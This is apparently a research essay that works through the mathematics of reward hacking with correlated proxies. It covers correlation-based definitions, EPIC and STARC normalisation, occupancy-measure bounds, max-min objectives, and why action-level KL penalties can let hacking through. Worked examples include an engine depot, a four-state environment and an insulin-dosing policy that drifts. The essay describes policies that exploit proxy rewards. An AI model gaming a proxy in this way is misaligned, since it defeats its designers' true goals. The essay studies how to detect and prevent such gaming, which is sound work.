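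An example with two states, A and B, shows the problem. In each state, the action determines the next state. The true reward is 1 in A and 0 in B, the discount factor is 0.9, and the program starts in either state with equal probability. The reference policy also picks each next state with equal probability, so it makes each of the four possible moves a quarter of the time. The proxy is the true reward with shaping, where the potential is twice the true reward (2 in A and 0 in B).

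| Move | True reward | Shaped proxy | After EPIC's correction, for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 1 | 1 + 1.8 − 2 = 0.8 | 0.45 |
| A to B | 1 | 1 + 0 − 2 = −1 | −0.45 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 1.8 − 0 = 1.8 | 0.45 |
| B to B | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |

The average true reward is 0.5 and the average proxy reward is 0.4. The average product of the two rewards is (0.8 − 1)/4 = −0.05, so their covariance is −0.05 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.25. The standard deviations are 0.5 and about 1.03, so the correlation is −0.25/(0.5 × 1.03), or about −0.49.

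Under Definition 4.1, this reward isn't a proxy. But every policy's normalized proxy return is its true return minus 0.1, so the two rewards rank all policies identically. A program that optimizes the proxy always moves to A, which raises the true return from 0.5 to 0.95, the highest possible.

Definition 4.1 also makes the opposite error. It was supposed to exclude the negated true reward, but it can admit the same objective with shaping added. If we reverse the sign of the shaped proxy, its correlation with the true reward becomes +0.49, so it now qualifies as a proxy even though it ranks policies in exactly the opposite order to the true reward. A program that optimizes it always moves to B, earns a true return of 0.05, and counts as reward hacking.

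Correlation compares rewards at the same moment, whereas a policy's return adds them up over time. The shaped proxy adds the reward for reaching A one step early, then subtracts reward for being there. The correlation depends on the size of the potential. It would be 0.74 if the potential were half the true reward, and zero if the potential were equal to the true reward.

According to a theorem used in *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by some combination of positive scaling, shaping, and redistribution among the possible next states that leaves each action's expected reward unchanged. Positive scaling doesn't affect correlation, and redistribution makes no difference because Laidlaw and colleagues define rewards on states and actions alone. Shaping is therefore the only one of these harmless changes that Definition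 4.1 gets wrong.

### Can we remove the shaping first?

Gleave and colleagues had already built a measure that does this, four years before the correlation-based definition appeared. It is called the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC, and it first converts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the capital letters are states and actions drawn independently from distributions that the user chooses. Shaping that raises the reward for arriving in a state also lowers the reward for leaving it, and the averages cancel both effects. EPIC then defines the distance between the two standardized rewards as √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is their correlation. The distance is 0 when ρ = 1 and 1 when ρ = −1.

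With uniform distributions, both rewards in the two-state example become 0.45 for a move to A and −0.45 for a move to B (last column of the table), so their correlation is 1 and their distance is 0. The reversed proxy has a distance of 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes EPIC as invariant to scale, shift and shaping.

However, we can't simply put EPIC into Definition 4.1. EPIC draws s′ and the other states independently, so it may score transitions that never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. Definition 4.1 is designed to ignore errors where the reference policy never goes, and EPIC's correction could reintroduce them.

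EPIC also serves a different purpose. Gleave and colleagues prove that if the distance is small, a policy optimized for one reward does nearly as well under the other as that reward's own optimal policy. In their bound, the shortfall is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖₂ × distance / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the reward used to judge the policies. K must be large enough that K times the probability of each transition in the comparison data is at least its probability under either optimal policy, at every time step. If the data came only from ordinary driving, K would be enormous for a car parked forever on the slip road. They therefore recommend data that cover all plausible transitions. A proxy that passes such a broad test is unlikely to be hackable, whereas Definition 4.1 is meant to admit proxies that look sensible and may still fail. Even EPIC's guarantee has its critics: Skalse and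 colleagues argue in *STARC* that it doesn't bound the worst-case loss once we consider all pairs of policies instead of only optimal ones.

The *STARC* paper gives another standard form that fits the reference policy better. It takes the reward for an action, subtracts the value of the current state, and adds the discounted value of the next state. A state's value is the total discounted reward that a chosen policy would earn from that state onward. If we choose the reference policy, the result is how much better an action is in the long run than the reference policy's usual behaviour in that state. In the two-state example, this again gives 0.45 and −0.45 for both rewards.

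But this correction would reclassify the depot's log. The original crew varies its behaviour only when an engine is worn, and then it keeps or replaces the engine equally often. Compared with that even split, replacing the engine adds about 0.17 to the total true reward and takes about 0.41 off the total on the log. The corrected correlation is −1 (with only one choice to compare, it could only be 1 or −1), so the log would no longer count as a proxy and the always-keep program would no longer count as hacking. The corrected test would usefully show in advance that the log favours the wrong decision, but it would also exclude a case that the definition was meant to capture, in which a measure looked sensible at each step and led to a bad outcome.

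For hand-written rewards, I'd keep the raw correlation and remove any shaping before calculating it. This is easy because the designer who added the shaping knows the potential function.

In RLHF the correction is simpler. Laidlaw and colleagues model each prompt and response as a single step with a discount factor of 0, so shaping amounts to adding the same constant to the reward for every response to a given prompt. A reward model trained on comparisons may contain such constants by accident. Subtracting each prompt's average score under the reference model, for both the proxy and true rewards, removes them. It also reveals when a reward model has learned only which prompts tend to get good responses. Such a model can have a positive raw correlation with the true reward, but it can't help choose between responses to a prompt because it gives them all the same score.

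## What does correlation under the reference policy guarantee?

The always-keep program exploited the depot's log despite a correlation of 0.86. But correlation does limit how much a policy can lose if it stays close enough to the reference policy. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues gives a formula for this limit.

### The bound and its proof

The theorem uses the two standardized rewards from Definition 4.1, Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. Under the reference policy's occupancy measure μ₀, each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their product averages r. Averaging Z and Z̃ under another policy's occupancy measure μ gives that policy's standardized gains, g in true reward and g̃ in proxy reward. A policy optimized for the proxy is reward hacking if g is negative.

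Theorem 5.1 applies to any policy that meets the support condition, which means that it visits only state-action pairs that the reference policy sometimes visits. For such a policy,

g ≥ [g̃ − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures.

The proof starts from the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, E = Z̃ − rZ. Its average is g̃ − rg under the new policy and 0 under the reference policy. Subtracting the second average from the first gives

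g̃ − rg = Σ (μ − μ₀) × E

The next step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which states that if we multiply two lists of numbers term by term and add up the products, the total is at most the square root of (sum of squares of the first list × sum of squares of the second). To apply it, we split each term of the sum into √μ₀ × E and (μ − μ₀)/√μ₀. The squares of the first factor add up to the average of E² under the reference policy. The squares of the second add up to Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀, which is the chi-squared divergence. So

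g̃ − rg ≤ √(average of E² under μ₀ × χ²)

Only the average of E² remains. E has a mean of 0, so this average is its variance:

variance of Z̃ + r² × variance of Z − 2r × covariance = 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r²

Substituting 1 − r² and rearranging gives the theorem. The proof needs the support condition because it divides by √μ₀. The chi-squared divergence appears because Cauchy–Schwarz pairs it with the variance of the error. Other assumptions about the error lead to other divergences.

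For the depot's always-keep program, r is 0.856, g̃ is 0.539 and χ² is 2.04. The theorem's lower bound on the gain in true reward is −0.232, only slightly below the actual gain of −0.222.

If both rewards depend only on the state, the same proof works with occupancy measures over states. The resulting bound is at least as good, because ignoring actions cannot increase the divergence.

### An objective that can't do worse than the reference policy

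We can't maximize the true return directly, but we can maximize the bound. Multiplying it by rσ̃ and dropping the constant J(π₀, R̃) gives the objective that Laidlaw and colleagues propose:

maximize J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1 − r²)

The coefficient λ is the standard deviation of the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain. When the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward, λ is zero and no penalty is needed. As r approaches zero, λ rises towards σ̃.

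The reference policy has a divergence of zero from itself, so its score is J(π₀, R̃). A policy that maximizes the objective must score at least as high. The numerator of the bound is therefore at least zero, so g is also at least zero, and the policy isn't reward hacking. This holds for any policy that meets the support condition and scores at least as well as the reference policy, so training doesn't have to find the exact maximum.

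A policy that scores strictly higher has a positive bound, so it must earn more true reward than the reference policy. Developers can estimate the proxy returns and the divergence from samples. The correlation r is harder to estimate because it involves the true reward. But the bound for a fixed policy rises with r, so an underestimate of r gives a weaker guarantee that is still valid.

Overestimating r can lead the depot to approve a harmful policy. If the depot believed that r was 0.95 instead of 0.856, it would calculate a bound of +0.10 for the always-keep program and approve the program, which actually loses 0.22 standard deviations of true reward.

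With the correct r, λ is 0.32 and the scores are as follows.

| Policy | Proxy return | √χ² | Penalized score | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crew (reference policy) | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Always keep | 1.00 | 1.43 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Replace every worn engine | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The crew also scores higher than every policy in between, so the depot maximizes the penalized objective by leaving maintenance as it is. This prevents the hacking but misses the best policy, which scores lower than the crew in the log even before the penalty.

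The strength of the guarantee also depends on how good the reference policy is. A corollary in the same paper shows that if the reference policy's true return is within ε standard deviations of the best possible, so is the true return of any policy with a bound of at least zero. If the reference policy is poor, the theorem guarantees only that such a policy is no worse than the reference policy.

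The guarantee also holds for the shaped and negated reward from the earlier two-state example, which counts as a proxy under Definition 4.1 even though it ranks policies in reverse order. Any policy that raises the return on that proxy lowers the true return, so the bound for that policy must be negative.

### The exact worst case

Theorem 5.1 gives a valid lower limit, but the true gain might never get that low. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the exact worst case by fixing the proxy, the correlation and the policy, then finding the true reward under which the policy does worst.

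We can get their answer by splitting both the true reward and the likelihood ratio into a part that follows the proxy and a part that doesn't. Any standardized true reward with correlation r has the form

Z = rZ̃ + √(1 − r²) × W

where W has an average of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with the proxy under the reference policy. These conditions are the only restrictions on W. The likelihood ratio splits in the same way:

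μ/μ₀ − 1 = g̃Z̃ + U

where U is also uncorrelated with the proxy. The left-hand side has an average square of χ², so U has an average square of χ² − g̃².

The true gain is the average of (μ/μ₀ − 1) × Z under the reference policy. After multiplying out, only two terms survive:

g = rg̃ + √(1 − r²) × (average of U × W)

By Cauchy–Schwarz again, the last average is at least −√(χ² − g̃²). It reaches this value when W is proportional to −U, so the exact worst case is

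rg̃ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g̃²)

The worst true reward for a policy agrees with the proxy only as much as the correlation requires. Apart from that agreement, it is low wherever the policy spends more time than the reference policy does, after subtracting the part of that difference that follows the proxy.

Liu and colleagues get the same formula with Lagrange multipliers, a standard tool for optimizing under constraints. Fixing the variance puts the possible true rewards on the surface of a sphere, which isn't a convex set, so they then have to show that their solution is the minimum. They argue that a linear function on a sphere has only two stationary points, its maximum and its minimum.

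For the always-keep program, the exact worst case is −0.222, which is also the program's actual gain. The two match because the crew visits only three state-action pairs, which leaves two possible choices for W. With the mean and standard deviation of the true reward fixed, only two true rewards have the right correlation with the log. One is the reward in Rawat's example. The other gives 0.54 for running a good engine, 1.34 for running a worn one and −0.5 for replacing a worn one. Anyone who knows about engines would rule out the second, but knowing the correlation alone isn't enough to do so.

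The max-min objective follows directly. It chooses the policy whose worst case is best:

maximize rg̃ − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g̃²)

The mean and standard deviation of the true reward don't affect which policy has the best worst case, because they shift and scale every policy's worst case equally. The reference policy scores zero, so the chosen policy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy if the true reward has the assumed correlation.

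### Why both bounds turn positive together

Liu and colleagues call the guarantee behind the original objective weak. Their formula gives a higher bound almost everywhere, but the two formulas certify exactly the same policies.

The simplest way to see this is to treat correlations as cosines of angles. Let α be the angle between the proxy and the true reward, so cos α = r. Let θ be the angle between the proxy and the likelihood ratio, so

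cos θ = g̃ / √χ²

The correlation between the likelihood ratio and the proxy under the reference policy is high when the optimized policy has moved towards state-action pairs in proportion to how well they score on the proxy. The gain in true reward is √χ² times the correlation between the likelihood ratio and the true reward.

If the true reward is α away from the proxy and the likelihood ratio is θ away from it, the true reward and the likelihood ratio are furthest apart when they lie on opposite sides of the proxy. The angle between them is then α + θ. So the exact worst case is

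√χ² × cos(α + θ)

Expanding the cosine gives the formula from Liu and colleagues. In the same notation, the bound from Theorem 5.1 is

√χ² × (cos θ − sin α) / cos α

The exact worst case is positive when α + θ is below 90 degrees. The bound from Theorem 5.1 is positive when cos θ is greater than sin α. Since sin α equals cos(90° − α), this is the same condition. In terms of the original quantities, both bounds are positive when

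g̃ > √(1 − r²) × √χ²

In the engine example, α is 31.1 degrees and θ is 67.8 degrees. They add up to 98.9 degrees, so neither bound is positive.

The gap between the bounds is

√χ² × tan α × (1 − sin(α + θ))

For a changed policy and an imperfect proxy, the two bounds are equal only when α + θ is exactly 90 degrees, where both are zero. At all other values, the exact worst case is higher. A developer can therefore use either formula to check whether a policy is certified as an improvement, but needs the exact one to calculate the minimum guaranteed improvement.

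The two objectives can still have different optimal policies. Suppose a small change to the policy raises √χ² by a small amount δ. The change improves the original objective only if g̃ rises by more than δ sin α, and it improves the max-min objective only if g̃ rises by more than δ sin α / sin(α + θ). The second threshold is higher unless α + θ is 90 degrees, so the max-min objective requires a larger increase in proxy reward for each further departure from the reference policy.

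### A three-state example

Laidlaw and colleagues use Lemma A.4 to show that the bound can be positive. They claim that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is some problem where the bound is positive and the policy that maximizes it also maximizes the true reward.

The proof uses a one-step problem with three states. The policy's choice matters only in the first state, where the reference policy picks each of the two actions half the time. The table shows the case r = 0.8, with a new policy that always takes the better action.

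| State and action | Reference policy's share | New policy's share | Standardized proxy | Standardized true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state, better action | 0.025 | 0.05 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| First state, worse action | 0.025 | 0 | −4.24 | −4.24 |
| Second state | 0.475 | 0.475 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| Third state | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.32 | −0.32 |

The two rewards agree in the first state and are opposite in the other two, where the policy has no influence. Both gains are therefore 0.05 × 4.24 = 0.212. The chi-squared divergence is 0.025²/0.025 for each of the two actions, which adds up to 0.05. This gives:

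- Theorem 5.1: (0.212 − 0.6 × √0.05) / 0.8 = 0.097
- Exact worst case: 0.8 × 0.212 − 0.6 × √(0.05 − 0.045) = 0.127
- Actual gain: 0.212

So Theorem 5.1 certifies a bit less than half of the improvement, and the exact worst case certifies 60%.

The printed proof appears to contain an error. If the new policy takes the better action with probability 1/2 + Δ, the chi-squared divergence is (1 − r)Δ², but the proof uses half of this. The halved value makes the bound positive for every r, whereas the full value makes it positive only when √(1 − r) < 1/√2, that is, when r > 1/2. At r = 0.4, the printed formula gives a bound of +0.18 for a policy that always takes the better action, but the correct bound is −0.08.

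The lemma is still true, because a different example works for every r. Let the proxy vary in the first state and be zero in the other two. Let the true reward be r times the proxy in the first state, and let it differ between the second and third states so that its variance is 1. Moving towards the better action then changes the policy exactly in line with the proxy, so θ is 0 and the bound is positive at any correlation. The better action also earns more true reward, as the lemma requires.

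### How much can the bound promise?

The formula in Theorem 5.1 divides by r, which seems to suggest that a proxy with a lower correlation promises a larger gain. Lemma A.2 addresses this worry by putting a cap on the bound:

bound ≤ √χ² × (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r

It follows because g̃ can't exceed √χ², since a cosine can't exceed 1. The factor multiplying √χ² rises with r and is close to r/2 when r is small, so a weakly correlated proxy can guarantee only a small gain for a given departure from the reference policy.

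Strictly speaking, a rising cap doesn't prove that the bound itself rises. We can check this by differentiating the bound with respect to r while holding the policy's proxy gain and divergence fixed. The result is (√χ²/√(1 − r²) − g̃)/r², which is positive because g̃ is at most √χ². (The paper's prose twice describes the bound as decreasing in r, which is the wrong way round.)

For each correlation between the proxy and true reward, the table's second column gives the value that the correlation between the likelihood ratio and the proxy must exceed before either formula guarantees an improvement. The other two columns give the largest gain each formula can guarantee, as a multiple of √χ².

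| Correlation r | Ratio–proxy correlation to exceed | Cap on Theorem 5.1's bound | Cap on the exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.954 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.436 | 0.63 | 0.9 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if almost all of the policy's change follows the proxy. This is hard in a complex environment, because a policy usually can't visit high-scoring situations more often without also changing how often it visits many others. Each of these side effects adds to the divergence without adding to the proxy gain. Definition 4.1 admits any proxy with a positive correlation, but the theorem is unlikely to guarantee an improvement unless the correlation is fairly high.

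### Improvements that the bound can't certify

Lemma A.3 shows that the bound can miss real improvements. For any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a problem where some policy meets the support condition and raises both the proxy and true returns, but no permitted policy has a positive bound.

The example from Laidlaw and colleagues at r = 0.5 is another one-step problem, this time with two states. The policy chooses between two actions in the first state and always takes the same action in the second. The reference policy visits each of the three resulting state-action pairs a third of the time. The new policy always takes action 1 in the first state.

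| State and action | Reference policy's share | New policy's share | Proxy | True reward | Alternative true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First state, action 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First state, action 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Second state | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The reference policy's return is 0 under all three rewards. The new policy improves on this, with a proxy return of 1/3 and a true return of 2/3. But the bound from Theorem 5.1 is −0.60, and the exact worst case is −0.41. Smaller shifts towards action 1 don't help, because they reduce the proxy gain and √χ² in the same proportion.

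The last column, which isn't in the paper, shows why a better formula couldn't certify the improvement without more information about the true reward. The alternative reward also has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy and the same mean and variance as the true reward. If it were the true reward, the new policy's return would be −1/3. A designer who knows only the proxy and the correlation can't tell which of the two rewards is the true one, so any guarantee based on that information has to hold for both.

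The same thing can happen at any imperfect correlation. If θ is between 90° − α and 90°, the proxy return rises but neither formula certifies the policy. The true return also rises if the true reward lies on the same side of the proxy as the likelihood ratio, because the angle between the true reward and the likelihood ratio is then only the difference between α and θ.

Laidlaw and colleagues take this as evidence that it's hard to state general conditions under which the bound can be positive. They rely on experiments to show that penalized training often improves the true return. That is reasonable, but the policies in those experiments may have improved without the bound guaranteeing it, as happens here.

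### Rewards built from known features

One way to give the designer more information is to restrict which true rewards are possible. Liu and colleagues do this in a second version of their method, partly because they worry that the general version is too cautious and that its worst-case rewards may be implausible. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

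In the traffic environment, the features could be commute time, speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles. The designer knows the features but not their weights w, and the method looks for the worst weights for which the true reward has the required correlation with the proxy.

A policy's return under such a reward depends only on its average value of each feature. Two policies with the same averages have the same return whatever the weights are, even if they visit very different states. The method can therefore miss unusual behaviour that leaves these averages unchanged.

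This can make a large difference. Suppose a policy has a proxy gain of 0.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 2, and r is 0.8. The exact worst case over all true rewards is

0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × √(2 − 0.36) = −0.29

Now suppose that the proxy is also built from the features, and that the change in the feature averages accounts for only 0.5 of the divergence. This smaller number replaces χ² in the formula, because the rest of the change can't affect a reward built from the features. The worst case becomes

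0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × √(0.5 − 0.36) = +0.26

The policy is the same, but the assumption about features is enough to certify it.

Liu and colleagues also require the weights to be at least zero, which is natural if the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. This rules out more true rewards but means that the worst weights no longer have a simple general formula. To get around this, they use whitening, which mixes the features into new ones that are uncorrelated and equally scaled under the reference policy. (Strictly, the method makes the average product of two different features zero, which is the same thing when the features have an average of zero.) The minimization then separates into one small problem for each new feature:

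worst weight = the larger of 0 and q / (2λ₃)

q measures how much more of the feature the new policy gets, after corrections for the correlation and mean constraints. λ₃ is a negative multiplier that enforces the variance constraint. The formula appears in the paper with both signs, but minimizing gives the one shown here. A numerical optimizer finds the multipliers, and ordinary reinforcement learning then updates the policy using the resulting reward.

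This step can exclude true rewards that the original restriction allows, because the method requires the weights on the new, mixed features to be non-negative, rather than the original weights. Suppose two features each have an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 with each other under the reference policy. A true reward equal to the first feature has original weights of 1 and 0, which are allowed. After whitening, its weights are about 0.97 and −0.26, so the method excludes it. The calculated worst case may therefore not be the real one. Dropping the sign restriction would avoid this, but would make the policy more cautious.

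Whitening also requires the reference policy's behaviour to vary in every combination of the features, because otherwise the calculation divides by zero. Whitening d features takes memory proportional to d² and time proportional to d³.

In the linear version, people can read the worst-case weights. If most of the weight falls on one feature, the policy is most vulnerable to errors in how the proxy treats that feature, and the designer can check for them. In the general version, the worst case is a separate number for every state-action pair, which is much harder to interpret.

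The guarantee for the linear version depends on having the right features. In the traffic experiments by Liu and colleagues, the proxy uses speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles, while the true reward uses commute time instead of speed. If a developer takes the features from the proxy alone, the true reward may not be a weighted sum of them. The method could then certify a policy that parks a car on the slip road, because no weighting of those features would include the commute times of the drivers stuck behind that car.

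## Why does a penalty on action probabilities miss reward hacking?

Theorem 5.1 shows that penalizing the divergence between occupancy measures limits the loss of true reward. The KL penalty in RLHF instead compares action probabilities, which is much easier because developers can read them directly from the two policies. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the guarantee does not hold for this kind of penalty.

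### Theorem A.5

Their result covers a broad family of penalties. An f-divergence takes the ratio of two probabilities, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result under the reference distribution. KL divergence uses f(u) = u ln u, and chi-squared divergence uses f(u) = (u − 1)². An action-level penalty calculates such a divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each state, then averages it over the states that the optimized policy visits. The penalized objective is

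proxy gain − g(average action-level divergence)

where the proxy gain is the improvement in proxy return over the reference policy. The function g sets the strength of the penalty. It can multiply the divergence by a coefficient or take its square root, as long as it is strictly increasing and g(0) = 0.

Theorem A.5 shows that for any correlation r between 0 and 1, any continuous f of this kind and any g, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy where some policy has a positive penalized objective but earns less true reward than the reference policy. The environment can depend on the penalty, which matters because the designer has to choose the penalty before knowing the environment.

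The proof uses an environment with four states. A program in state 1, 2 or 4 stays there forever. In state 3 it can stay or move to state 4. The table shows the case r = 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.99. The reference policy leaves state 3 with probability 0.01 at each step, and the new policy leaves with probability 0.02.

| State | Chance of starting there | Reference policy's share of time | New policy's share of time | True reward | Proxy reward |
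|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.24875 | 0.125 | 0.0835 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.00125 | 0.125 | 0.1665 | −1 | 1 |

The proxy and true rewards agree in the first two states, where the reference policy spends three quarters of its time, and are opposite in the other two. Both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so their correlation is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The new policy moves about 4% of its time from state 3 to state 4, which raises the proxy return by 0.083 and lowers the true return by the same amount.

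The action probabilities differ only in state 3, where the KL divergence is

0.98 × ln(0.98/0.99) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) = 0.0039

The new policy spends 8.35% of its time there, so the average action-level KL is about 0.0003. With a coefficient of 1, the penalty hardly reduces the proxy gain of 0.083, and the new policy still scores higher on the objective.

The occupancy penalty gives a different answer. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' shares of time is 0.0276, and its square root is 0.166. Multiplying by √(1 − r²), or 0.866, gives a penalty of 0.144, which exceeds the proxy gain. (This counts states only, which is enough here because the rewards don't depend on the action. Counting state-action pairs gives 0.145.)

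The gap remains if we use chi-squared in both cases instead of KL in one. Putting the action-level chi-squared divergence into the same formula, with the same square root and coefficient, gives a penalty of only 0.025. The next table repeats the calculation for three discount factors. In each row, the reference policy leaves state 3 with probability 1 − γ and the new policy leaves twice as often.

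| Discount factor | Proxy gain and true loss | Average action-level KL | Action-level chi-squared penalty | Occupancy chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.080 | 0.0038 | 0.084 | 0.139 |
| 0.99 | 0.083 | 0.00033 | 0.025 | 0.144 |
| 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.00003 | 0.008 | 0.144 |

The action-level chi-squared penalty barely rejects the new policy at a discount factor of 0.9 and fails to reject it at 0.99. With a larger coefficient, it would still fail, but at a higher discount factor. The coefficient on the average KL would have to be 21 in the first row, 254 in the second and about 2,600 in the third to cancel the proxy gain.

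The general proof works the same way. The new policy is always twice as likely as the reference policy to leave state 3, so the ratio for leaving is 2. As the discount factor approaches 1, leaving becomes rarer at each step, so this ratio gets less weight in the average, while the ratio for staying approaches 1. The divergence therefore shrinks to zero for any continuous f. But there are also more steps in which to leave, so the new policy still spends about a third more time in state 4 than the reference policy. The proxy gain is at least (1 − r)/8 whenever the discount factor is at least 0.5, and a discount factor close enough to 1 makes the penalty smaller than this bound.

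The theorem guarantees only that some bad policy scores above the reference policy. In this environment, the policy that maximizes the objective is also bad, because every policy that raises the proxy return lowers the true return by the same amount. With a coefficient of 1 on the average KL and a discount factor of 0.99, the maximizing policy leaves state 3 with probability about 0.85 at each step. It loses 0.244 in true return, close to the largest possible loss.

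This is a worst case, built so that the proxy is wrong about the only decision that matters. Training with the occupancy penalty can't improve on the reference policy here either, and at best matches it. Action-level penalties can work well in less extreme environments. In the traffic experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, a well-tuned action-level KL penalty raised the median true reward from −2.28 thousand under the reference policy to −1.33 thousand.

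### Averages and sums over time

Differences in action probabilities, added up over time, do limit how far two policies' occupancy measures can differ, even though the four-state example might suggest that action probabilities are the wrong thing to measure. A lemma in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023) gives this limit for KL divergence, and *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses the same argument.

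Write D for the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures over state-action pairs, and H for the average action-level KL. The chain rule for KL divergence splits D into a part for states and a part for actions:

D = (KL divergence between the shares of time in each state) + H

The next step is to limit the first part. A policy's share of time in each state is a mixture. The starting distribution has weight 1 − γ, and the distribution of next states, reached from the policy's state-action pairs, has weight γ. Both policies have the same starting distribution, so it contributes no divergence. KL divergence is convex, which means that the divergence between two such mixtures is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their parts. Thus

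KL between states ≤ γ × KL between next states

Both policies also face the same environment, which turns state-action pairs into next states by the same rule. The data-processing inequality states that passing two distributions through the same random process can't increase their divergence. So the KL between next states is at most D, and substituting this into the chain rule gives

D ≤ γD + H, and therefore D ≤ H / (1 − γ)

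Dividing the average by 1 − γ gives the discounted sum of the action-level KLs over all steps, so the occupancy KL is at most this sum. In the four-state example with a discount factor of 0.99, the sum is 0.033 and the occupancy KL is 0.014. The average is 0.0003, which understates the occupancy KL by a factor of 44. By the inequality, this factor is at most 1/(1 − γ), often called the effective horizon, which is 100 here.

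Theorem A.5 relies on this missing factor. It applies g to the average and fixes g before the discount factor is chosen, so the penalty can't grow with the horizon as a summed penalty can. In the four-state example, the summed KL is 0.038, 0.033 and 0.032 for the three discount factors, so a coefficient of 3 is enough to reject the new policy in every row. The theorem is therefore narrower than Laidlaw and colleagues' description of it, that "almost *any* form" of action-level regularization fails to guarantee an improvement.

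A summed KL penalty still has to be scaled properly. Suppose that the new policy leaves state 3 with probability 0.012 instead of 0.02. The proxy gain falls to 0.023, but three times the summed KL falls to 0.006, so this smaller hack increases the objective. For small changes, the gain is proportional to the change and the KL is proportional to the square of the change. Taking the square root of the summed KL fixes this in the four-state example. Whether it gives a guarantee elsewhere depends on how large the proxy's errors can be.

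Summing can also penalize harmless changes. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves that the horizon inequality has no general reverse. For example, if actions don't affect what happens next, every policy spends the same share of time in each state, however much the action probabilities differ.

The action-level KL can also penalize a harmless change far more than a hack. In a variant of the four-state example, the reference policy chooses between two equivalent actions in state 1 with equal probability. A new policy that always picks the first action has the same returns, but its summed action-level KL is 0.375 × ln 2 / 0.01, or about 26, which is roughly 800 times the KL for the hack. The occupancy KL over state-action pairs also penalizes this change, but only by 0.26. Only an occupancy penalty over states alone ignores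 the change, and it is safe only if the rewards don't depend on the action.

### Slightly less insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the problem with the glucose environment, where the proxy penalizes insulin use. They compare the reference policy with one that tends to give slightly less insulin at each step. The two policies have similar action probabilities, but under the second, the patient's glucose levels are typically far outside the healthy range.

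A simplified model with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that doses under both policies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the new policy gives 0.2 units less on average. The KL divergence at each step is then 0.2²/2, or 0.02. Suppose also that each missing unit raises the patient's glucose by 1 point, and 95% of any rise carries over to the next step.

The shortfall eventually raises average glucose by 0.2/0.05, or 4 points. Random variation in doses also affects glucose, but high and low doses partly cancel, so the standard deviation of glucose is only about 3.2 points. The average has moved by 1.25 standard deviations, and the KL divergence between the two glucose distributions is about 0.78, 39 times the action-level KL. This change would therefore increase a penalty on glucose levels much more than a penalty on doses.

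The experiments fit this explanation. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 combinations of divergence and coefficient for action-level penalties in the glucose environment, and none gave a median true reward above the reference policy's. Weak penalties allowed severe hacking, and stronger ones at best returned the true reward to roughly the reference policy's level.

### Why RLHF has mostly escaped the problem

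Ordinary RLHF treats the whole response to a prompt as a single step with a discount factor of 0, a setting called a contextual bandit. The occupancy of a prompt and response is then the probability of the prompt times the probability of the response given that prompt. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the prompt's probability cancels in the ratio of their occupancies, leaving only the response probabilities.

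Laidlaw and colleagues use this cancellation in Lemma A.6 to show that the action-level and occupancy divergences are equal for every f-divergence. The standard RLHF penalty is therefore already an occupancy penalty. Liu and colleagues use the same lemma in their RLHF experiments to estimate the occupancy chi-squared divergence from response probabilities.

We can also treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as a separate action and the text so far as the state. The discount factor is then no longer 0, so Lemma A.6 doesn't apply. But Lemma A.7 shows that if the environment is deterministic and exactly one sequence of actions leads to each state, the occupancy KL still equals the discounted sum of the action-level KLs. Text generation meets both conditions because the text so far is a complete record of the tokens chosen.

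The proof writes the probability of reaching a piece of text as the product of its token probabilities. The logarithm of the ratio between the two policies is then a sum with one term for each token. A token chosen at step i appears in every later state, so its term counts again at every later step. The weights on these steps add up to

(1 − γ) × (γⁱ + γⁱ⁺¹ + γⁱ⁺² + …) = γⁱ

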